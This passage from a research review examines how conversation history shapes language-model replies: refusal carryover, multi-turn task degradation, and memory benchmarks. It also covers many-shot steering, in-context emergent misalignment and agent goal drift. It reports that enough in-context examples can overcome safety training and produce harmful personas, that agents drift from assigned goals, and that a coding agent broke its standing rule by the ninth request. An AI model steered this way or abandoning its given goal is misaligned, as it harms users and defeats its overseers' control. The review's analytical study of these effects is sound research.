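The effect was much weaker when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated. On SORRY-Bench the sum fell from 1.57 to 1.09. The angles hardly changed, though. Llama-3.1-8B's went from 67 to 69 degrees. The angle therefore seems to reflect how distinctly a model represents refusing and answering, rather than how strongly one refusal leads to another. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show causation.

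### Could similar questions produce the same pattern?

Sorting the questions creates a problem. Similar requests tend to be about equally dangerous, so a model could refuse several in a row simply because each deserved it. Imagine a model that can't see the history at all. It refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about gossip, and each conversation stays on one of these topics. Half the conversations are about each. After a refusal, the topic is weapons with a probability of 0.9, so the chance of another refusal is

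$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

By symmetry, the chance that an answer follows an answer is also 0.82. Without any carryover, the two chances add up to 1.64, which is higher than the real models' 1.57.

Shuffling the questions would bring this imaginary model's sum down to 1. The fall from 1.57 to 1.09 therefore can't distinguish carryover from similarity, since either would produce it. In two further versions, Simhi and colleagues found that the link between the sum and the angle disappeared when the questions alternated between two topics and returned when only the question immediately before was on the same topic. They conclude that the most recent turn matters most, but similarity between neighbouring questions would also produce these results.

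A better test keeps the question the same. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that had appeared after both a refusal and an answer. Adding their two probabilities gives 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer, a second set of requests. The averages for the three models in the main experiment were 1.57 and 1.59. The share due to similarity is probably large, but subtracting one set of figures from the other wouldn't give it exactly, because the models and the selection of questions differ.

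Another of their results shows that some carryover is real. In these experiments the models always chose the most likely next word, so the same input should give the same reply. Some questions came up in several conversations, with only the history differing. Llama refused in some conversations and answered in others for about 10% of these repeated questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer.

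Even when the question is the same, something earlier in the conversation could have caused both the previous refusal and the current one. Every conversation in the refusal experiments also opened with a sample refusal, so none had a neutral start. Changing only the previous reply, from a refusal to an answer, would show whether the previous refusal caused the current one.

### Does drift level off?

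Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that behavioural drift settles at a level rather than growing for as long as a conversation continues. They compare the model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and also has the original goal. At each turn $t$, they calculate $D_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next words. $D_t$ is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

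Their account has three parts: a pull that depends on the current divergence, random noise, and corrections such as reminders of the goal. To test it, they fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above $D^* = -a/b$ and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so $D^*$ was about 14.8.

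These figures appear to come from an eight-turn writing task. The system prompt required three bullet points in a formal tone and a set number of words, while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. Dongre and colleagues also had models play customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Divergence did not grow steadily in either case.

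The fitted slopes are weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. With a slope of −1, the equation becomes $D_{t+1} = a + \text{noise}$, so the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Independent random values around a fixed average would give the same slope, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B had slopes very close to −1, at −0.96 and −1.05. With reminders, Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of −2.44, which taken literally means that each deviation from the level leads to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would grow without limit. A line fitted to the seven changes in an eight-turn conversation is probably too uncertain to support either conclusion.

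The evidence shows only that divergence did not trend upward in short conversations. Much of the divergence may be unrelated to the history, since Llama and GPT-4.1 would give different probabilities even on the first turn. The measure also misses any drift the two models share, because both receive the same history.

Eight turns is also short, and accuracy in Şenol's bookkeeping dialogues fell steeply within twenty. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that in longer role-play dialogues, models followed their assigned persona less well as the conversation went on. In dialogues focused on the persona, the quality of their answers to general instructions also moved closer to that of the same models with no persona. Drift can level off in this way because little of the persona's effect remains.

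The evidence that reminders help is mixed but somewhat better. In the shopping and airline conversations, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%. A model judge also gave conversations with reminders higher scores, by about half a point or more on a five-point scale. The judge's input was the full conversation history, which may have included the reminders, so the scoring may not have been blind. In the writing task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

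### Why a test needs two scores

A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, since the toast, for example, should use Marta's name. A test of carryover therefore needs separate scores for ignoring irrelevant context (context isolation) and using relevant context (retention).

Many tests measure either whether a system recalls earlier information or whether it keeps that information out of unrelated requests, but not both. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Recall to Forgetting* that most tests of long-term memory check whether a system can retrieve a fact from past conversations. A system that always brought up every stored fact could do well on them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite problem, where memories from one part of a user's life turn up in the response to an unrelated request. The median failure rate across 18 models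 was 53%, though a system with no memory would never fail.

In an invented example, a tester gives requests to an assistant that can draw on a user's earlier chats. 100 of the requests need nothing from those chats, and another 100 each need one fact from them. The assistant gets either all the earlier chats, none of them, or whatever a filter selects.

| Invented results | Ignores irrelevant material (of 100) | Uses relevant material (of 100) | Simple average | Average if 3.4% of requests need the past |
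|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60 | 94 | 77% | 61% |
| Fresh start | 98 | 4 | 51% | 95% |
| Filter | 82 | 72 | 77% | 82% |

The full history and the filter have the same simple average, but the full history lets irrelevant material into 40 replies, while the filter loses 28 facts that the user needed. The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. With an allergy, for example, forgetting it is worse than mentioning it at the wrong time.

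The last column shows that the average also depends on the mix of requests. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 real messages between ten people and an AI companion, and estimated that 3.4% of the people's messages needed anything from outside the current thread. With that mix, the fresh start has a clearly higher average, even though it fails 96% of the requests that need the past. A tester who sampled real messages at random and reported one average would conclude that memory does more harm than good.

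Behnam and colleagues avoid this by adding messages that depend on the past and a separate set of 434 session openers that do not. Their results also show that an overall average can be misleading. A method that looked only at the most recent messages found the one it needed 95.9% of the time overall, but only 2.2% of the time when that message was far back.

They also found that wording affects the score. Models brought up the past more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, when the prompt called the same old messages "memories" rather than "earlier messages", even when nothing from the past was needed. A comparison of two memory systems should therefore use the same label for both, or the label may account for a difference in their scores.

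Each score also needs a reference point. In the invented example, the model fails two of the requests that need nothing from the past even from a fresh start, so the history can't be responsible for those failures. For requests that do need the past, the tester can put the required fact directly into the prompt. If the model still fails, it had trouble using the fact rather than finding it in the earlier turns.

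Separate scores are especially useful for AI companions, because a companion can keep its character while knowing little about the user. ANCHOR, a 2026 benchmark by Venkit and colleagues, scores persona and recall separately over 2,008 companion conversations, with 27 personas and three memory set-ups. According to Behnam and colleagues, it reports a "trajectory accuracy" of 44.4% for whether the companion keeps its character, which is hard to judge without knowing what score guessing would get. Recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three set-ups, so switching between them would not have fixed it. Behnam and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks also lists ANCHOR as having no test of holding back, so a companion would not lose points for bringing up the past unnecessarily.

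## How do a model's own earlier replies affect its next one?

By the time the user asks for her toast, the history contains forty of the model's own replies. All of them are short, and at least one, the guess about time zones, is wrong. Much of the research on how such replies affect later ones builds on an experiment that compared tasks given whole with tasks split over several messages.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

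In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same task in two ways. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The whole version puts all of this in a single message. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and another language model, playing the user, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A model that has been told about the 20 an hour and the 60, but not the melting, can already calculate an answer of 3 hours. The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving 12. If the model has already answered 3, it has to work out the right answer with its own wrong one still in the conversation.

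The experiment covered 15 models, the newest from early 2025, and six kinds of task: code, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, table captions and summaries. Scores were 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

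Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each task and compared its good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Splitting the tasks across several messages lowered the scores on good runs by 16% and widened the gap between good and bad runs by 112%. The models could still solve many of the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering before they have all the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying too heavily on those early answers. However, splitting a task also scatters its facts, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies.

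### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still do much worse on most tasks when they are split, but some do almost as well on split coding tasks as on whole ones. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and ran them on eight models. Average accuracy was 92% on whole tasks and 55% on split ones. The table shows three of the models' accuracy on whole tasks, then on split tasks.

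| Model | Code | Mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

The scores in the database column may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the small open model Gemma 4 26B, got 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks right. Such different models are unlikely to match so closely by chance, so the way the test splits or scores these tasks may limit the result. Chen and colleagues also scored more strictly than the original experiment, counting only the last reply instead of the best answer at any turn.

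In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the simulated user also changes details and moves between related tasks. After six such steps, GPT-5.5's accuracy in mathematics fell from 99% to 80.5%. On real software bugs, its accuracy fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%. Three other models dropped to zero on the bugs. At least one, GPT-5.1, repeatedly ran out of tool calls, so its score doesn't show that it had lost track of what the user wanted.

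### A misunderstanding rather than a loss of ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they and their users misread each other. A model that lacks information guesses reasonably at what a typical user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and only supplies the next fact, and the model may take this as approval. They conclude that larger models and better training can't solve this problem by themselves, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention.

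This argument works for the early turns but not for the last one. By then the user has supplied every fact, and models that receive the same facts in one list usually solve the task. The gap can also nearly disappear, as in the table's coding results, and training closed 75 to 100% of it in *Found in Conversation* (2026). A narrower version is more plausible, in which the model has the facts but fails to infer that a new one makes its earlier answer wrong. If so, removing the earlier answer should help.

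### Taking the replies out

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They first ran the split tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They then applied neutralisation, which meant replaying the same user messages, replacing every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last reply again.

Across 2,973 conversations, neutralisation raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same study, splitting the tasks had lowered scores by .186 on average, so neutralisation recovered about a seventh of the loss.

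Shorter input doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller sample of 264 conversations, replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by .069, and repeating the word to match each original reply's length raised them by .068.

The small average hides large effects in opposite directions. Neutralisation raised scores on tool calls by .223 but lowered them on code by .133, and it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by .149. The pattern is clearest in the 1,924 conversations where the answer was simply right or wrong:

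| Original result | Conversations | Result changed after neutralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong |

A quarter of the results changed, but the changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 108 right answers, or 5.6 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. After each replacement, the model answered all the later recorded user messages again. They did this in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one of the replacements improved the final score.

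This is compatible with an average gain of .027 because the two figures cover different conversations. The average includes conversations that had gone well, where removing a useful reply could do harm. Turn Surgery looked only at poor results, most of which had little room to get worse, and counted a conversation as a success if just one of about six attempts worked. Most individual replacements (57.6%) changed nothing.

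Part of the 63.7% is probably luck, because the models' output varied somewhat between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If each of six replacements had a 16% chance of improving the score by luck, about 65% of conversations would improve at least once. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 of the conversations, all three runs gave the same kind of result. Many of the effects therefore seem real, but rerunning the failed conversations without any replacement would show how many recover anyway.

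In two-thirds of the conversations that improved, replacing any one of several replies helped, which also complicates the idea that a model takes one wrong turn and never recovers. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help, so deleting only the oldest or only the newest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

### Failures that look steady

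Şenol found larger effects in a similar comparison. Three models worked on 48 of the split mathematics problems, seeing the user's messages either with or without their own earlier replies.

| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance. Mistral's failures suggest that it was imitating its earlier replies. Every reply had to end with either an answer or a fixed phrase asking for more information. With its earlier replies in context, Mistral tended to keep using the fixed phrase after the last fact had arrived. The fixed phrase may have made the pattern unusually easy to copy, which could help explain why Li and colleagues found much smaller effects in mathematics.

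Şenol also tested whether software could detect such failures without knowing the right answers. The measures included agreement between several attempts at the same reply, similarity in their wording, and contradictions between reasoning steps. None predicted failure on the split problems.

The bookkeeping dialogues from the same study, described earlier, show why these measures can mislead. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity of its attempts rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the measure of coherent reasoning slipped only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong stock total can calculate from it neatly and repeatedly. (These dialogues don't isolate the effect of the replies, because the history and the number of updates also grow.)

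Even a monitor that knew the right answers would miss moderate declines in a single conversation. Suppose it averages the last $W$ answers from each of $m$ conversations, and may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. To detect a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with 80% probability, it needs roughly

$$p_0 - p_1 \geq \frac{1.64\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

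If a model starts at 80% accuracy and operators use a window of 20 answers, the smallest drop in accuracy they can detect is about 24 percentage points in one conversation and about 5 points across 18 pooled conversations. Operators would therefore do better to pool conversations than to watch each one separately.

### Mistakes carried through real chats

Split tasks are artificial, since real users change the subject and complain about bad answers. Huang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real chats. A separate model, GPT-5, compared replies written with the full history to replies written with less of it. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder made the new replies modestly worse, but they stayed on topic about as well.

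Huang and colleagues call it context pollution when a model relies too heavily on an earlier reply and carries over its mistakes or style. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged this in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%. In 39 of these, the model stuck to the content or approach of an earlier answer although the user had asked for something else. In another 30 it reused unsuitable code, and in 27 it repeated a false fact. It rarely reused a reasoning style or a formula. In one example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a user asked it to reflect on some code and it wrote another version of the code instead.

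When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, all 96 cases in the three main categories disappeared. A model can't repeat a false fact from a reply that is no longer there, so this result shows less than it seems to. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 treated the inserted text as its own, apologising that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

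### Earlier replies as examples to copy

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why models repeat themselves. They measured attention in agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a maze. When a model was writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, it paid unusually high attention to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. The researchers call this tendency conversational inertia.

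Induction heads are a plausible mechanism. These parts of a model find earlier text that resembles the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. They may underlie in-context learning. If so, they would lead a model to copy its own replies as well as the user's examples. In the debugging session, the model has ended forty replies after one line. When it finishes the first line of the toast, the end-of-message markers at the matching places in those replies would make it more likely to stop there.

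The share of attention going to earlier replies grew as conversations got longer, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same. Removing older rounds from the history improved performance. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 54 with the full history, 65 with only the last six rounds, and 69 when software let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. In the maze environment, this last method raised its score from 39 to 83.

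These gains don't prove that copying caused the failures, because clearing the history also removes old observations and shortens the input. Clearing the history lowered attention to matching positions by only 7%. Replies that follow the same template might also produce this attention pattern without being harmful. In Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues found that the amount of attention a reply received didn't predict whether removing it helped or changed nothing. The evidence that models copy their earlier replies is stronger than the evidence that this attention pattern explains the copying. Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist inertia, which a later section discusses.

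### When another model wrote the replies

Software sometimes changes the model in the middle of a conversation, for example after an upgrade or when a provider's service fails. The new model then continues from replies it didn't write. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and the second wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply.

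On a test with three rounds of cumulative instructions about format and wording, the largest gain in success rate from switching models was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest drop was almost 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano. The score also depends on how well the first model followed the early instructions, so some of GPT-5 nano's gain may reflect Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on those instructions rather than an improvement in GPT-5 nano's replies.

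The other test avoids this problem by scoring only the last of ten answers about a passage. The effects were smaller, at most about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 16 of the 72 model switches had a statistically reliable effect. The passage was still in the context window, so the second model could have checked it instead of relying on the earlier answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher after any other model's answers than after its own, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the model that did worse when Li and colleagues neutralised its replies, so it may depend unusually heavily on having written the earlier turns itself.

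Khraishi and colleagues summarise the effect of changing from model $A$ to model $B$ as

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $\alpha_A$ is how much $A$'s replies help or harm whichever model continues, $\beta_B$ is how well $B$ continues from replies it didn't write, and $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is whatever is particular to the pair. The first three terms account for 70 to 74% of the variation. Models' $\alpha$ values were moderately correlated across the two tests (about 0.6), but their $\beta$ values were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so a model that takes over well in one kind of task may do badly in another. Among agents, the second model can also pick up the first one's behavioural drift, as the next section explains.

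### When the next reply needs the earlier ones

Earlier replies often contain work that the user wants to continue. In one of the real chats that Huang and colleagues describe, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the assistant's list of references, nobody could tell which one the user meant. Neutralisation probably lowered scores on code for the same reason. A model that can't see its draft has to rebuild the program from requirements scattered across several messages. Even a wrong reply, such as the guess about time zones, can keep the model from suggesting the same thing again.

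GPT-4o-mini also did better with the whole history than with any shortened version in two of the eight agent test environments, one involving household tasks and the other online shopping. Wan and colleagues warn that clearing the history can cause failures when a task depends on something the agent learned early on.

Summaries may keep the useful content without the wording that a model might copy. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best of the shortened histories they tried, and often worked better than keeping the full text. The new replies were about 25% shorter. A summary is less suitable when the next request needs the exact text, such as a line of code or the second reference in a list.

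They also built a filter that decides at each turn whether the model should see its earlier replies. A classifier estimates the probability $P$ that the judge would prefer a reply written with them. The filter keeps them if

$$P - \lambda \frac{l}{\bar{l}} \geq \tau$$

where $l$ is the length of the earlier replies, $\bar{l}$ is their average length across the data, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set how much the developer cares about cost. The filter kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens, so it saved money without improving the replies.

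The filter keeps or removes all earlier replies together, even though one conversation can contain both helpful and harmful ones. Turn Surgery can distinguish them, but only by rerunning a finished conversation many times and checking the results against a known answer. An assistant in the middle of a chat would have to predict which replies to drop, a problem Li and colleagues leave to future work.

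## How do many examples of a behaviour in the context change what a model does?

In many-shot steering, many examples of a behaviour in the context make a model more likely to behave the same way. A developer may put the examples there on purpose, but they can also build up in an ordinary conversation, such as when a model gives forty one-line answers before the user asks for a toast.

One explanation is that each example counts as evidence about which behaviour is wanted. A single short answer is weak evidence, because almost any assistant would sometimes give one. Forty short answers in a row are much more likely from an assistant that always answers briefly than from one that adjusts the length of its answers to the request.

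### Evidence that adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. They compare how strongly a model favours a target behaviour with how strongly it favours everything else, and express the comparison as odds. After $N$ examples of the behaviour, the log odds are

$$\log o = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

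The prior $b$ is the log odds of the behaviour before any examples, and it is negative for a behaviour that the model normally avoids. $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value. The term $am$ covers activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs. $m$ is the strength of this push, and $a$ is how strongly the model responds to it. The probability of the behaviour is $1/(1+e^{-\log o})$, so log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%.

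An ideal reasoner would give every matching example the same weight, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. But earlier research had found that each further example improves a language model's predictions by less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply $N$ by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

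Suppose a model would write a one-line toast about once in 400 attempts, which is a prior of −6. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, with no steering. These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that one-line answers about code count fully as evidence about toasts.

| One-line answers in the history | Evidence ($\sqrt{N}$) | Log odds | Chance of a one-line toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
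| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

Each additional answer adds less evidence than the one before, yet the change in behaviour looks sudden. The first 16 answers raise the chance by 12 percentage points and the next 20 raise it by 38, because the same change in log odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near zero. A tester who stopped after ten short answers would probably conclude that the history had no effect.

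The number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not is

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 36 in the toast example. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would lower it to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 64.

### How well does the formula fit?

Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would make statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before each question, the model saw up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Half of the fitting answers were "yes" and half were "no", so a model couldn't match the persona's answers just by repeating one word.

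The formula's predictions correlated closely with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B (0.98), Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98) and Gemma-2-9B (0.97). For the crossover point $N^*$, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

Bigelow and colleagues calculated these correlations on steering strengths they had held back when fitting the formula's four parameters. They did not hold back longer runs of examples, so the results show that the formula describes the whole curve well, but not that it can use the first ten examples to predict behaviour after a hundred. They also fitted averages over many prompts, and individual conversations may be less regular. The pattern disappeared under very strong steering, which pushed answers towards 50% however many examples the model had seen.

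A different formula fits about as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also start from a prior and add evidence, but in their formula the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. They fitted it to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theory behind it and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. In very small models they had trained themselves, their formula best predicted a whole curve from its first 5%. They conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with weighing evidence this way, but that they haven't proved that models do so.

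The choice of formula affects how many examples it takes to overcome training. Suppose training makes a behaviour rarer by lowering its prior from −6 to −12. If evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, overcoming the lower prior takes twice as many examples as before. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, or 144 instead of 36. In both cases, enough examples will overcome the training.

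Arora and colleagues found signs of this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training to follow instructions. Training had lowered the prior for undesirable personas, but the model still adopted them when given enough examples. Long runs of examples have also weakened the effects of models' safety training. But training can change more than the prior. In the very small models, a method that rewards one behaviour over another also changed how well the models could produce each behaviour.

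### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Examples can also have effects beyond the behaviour they show. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow harmful behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after changing models' weights through further training. Afonin and colleagues (2026) then produced it with examples in the prompt alone. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it got worse when instructions gave priority to the context.

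A prompt full of bad examples exposes the model to harmful text and also gives it a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the two by keeping the text fixed and changing how they presented it. They presented eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports either as an assistant's answers, for the model to continue, or as extracts from documents, for it to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them on other subjects.

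Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more misaligned replies when the advice was presented as answers to continue than when it was presented as documents. The difference was 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports, and fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned with documents. Liu and colleagues found a gap in all ten sets of advice they tried. It remained when they kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime. On those questions, 29% of replies were misaligned after finance examples and 1% after finance documents.

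They then added a request to continue in the style of the text and compared the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length.

| Documents about finance | Misaligned replies without the request | Misaligned replies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0% | 54% |
| Safe | 0% | 0% |

So neither the harmful text nor the request was enough by itself. This fits the idea that examples serve as evidence about which behaviour is wanted. A quoted document shows what its author thinks, but gives little evidence about how the assistant should reply. The table also has a simpler explanation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge: a model that follows instructions will behave badly if told to imitate something bad.

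Other results from the study are harder to explain by a steady build-up of evidence. Gemini's misalignment from finance examples was strongest with two to eight of them and weaker with more, because the model began to refuse. In the formula, more examples can only make the behaviour more likely. The effect also varied between models, with Grok 4.1 showing a smaller gap of 11 points for finance and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showing none.

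The test most relevant to ordinary conversations placed the bad advice in real earlier turns instead of a block of examples. Without a request to continue, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned replies less than 5% of the time. Adding the request raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points, whether the advice had come from the assistant or a tool. Grok's rate for finance rose to 35% when the advice had come from the assistant, but stayed below 2% when it had come from a tool. The source of the earlier text therefore affects how some models reply. A few bad replies in a chat seem unlikely to make these two models misaligned in general, although they could lead to more bad replies on the same subject.

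How the developer labels the text also matters. When Liu and colleagues added a system message marking the advice as untrusted evidence, Gemini's rate fell from 40–56% to zero, even though the user's message still asked it to continue. They didn't test this protection against attackers who adapt to it.

### Agents that drift from their goals

An agent produces a long record of its own actions, and each action is an example of how to act next. If the agent's task changes, those actions become examples of the wrong behaviour. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether this leads to goal drift, where an agent moves away from its given goal.

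In their simulation, a model manages an investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies the fund owns, and the model buys and sells shares over several trading quarters. In some runs, emails and news articles encourage it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit. In others, the system prompt tells it to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions.

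Arike and colleagues measured drift through action as

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into shares matching its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a comparison run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent invests 80% correctly in the comparison run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. (Negative values count as zero.) A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much of the fund remains in shares that the agent should have sold.

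Pressure alone caused a lot of drift when the system prompt merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced these scores, but it wasn't enough to prevent drift when the agent had to return from a temporary goal. Most models drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, it only sometimes failed to sell enough of its old shares.

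The length of the record since the original goal was given explains little of this drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was then much lower than after the real phase, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. A model that imitated these strings couldn't trade, so it would get the highest drift score. Scores rose as the number of meaningless replies grew, and tended to be higher for the models that had drifted most in the original test. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence for imitation, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The test is also limited because a model that copies nonsense has stopped following its instructions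 but hasn't adopted profit as its goal.

Imitation would also explain why agents coped better with pressure than with a change of goal. An agent that has pursued the right goal from the start has many good examples in its context, and copying them keeps it pursuing that goal. Conversational inertia, described in the previous section as the tendency to repeat earlier replies, would also help.

However, an agent that has followed a rule in earlier turns doesn't always keep following it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve programming requests in a row. In one experiment, the rule put speed ahead of an extra security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Imitating its own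 earlier turns should have made it more likely to keep following the rule, so imitation was probably not the only influence on its behaviour.

GPT-5 mini didn't drift in the same way when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Saebo and colleagues think that agents give way more easily to arguments that match values they learned in training. In the terms of the formula, behaviour that training encourages starts with a higher prior, so it needs less evidence. The direction depends on the model, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy. With only ten runs per condition and no test that removed the earlier turns, the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated arguments from that of the agent's own growing record. (Reading can also shift the opinions that a model expresses, which a later section covers.)

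### Taking over from an agent that has already drifted

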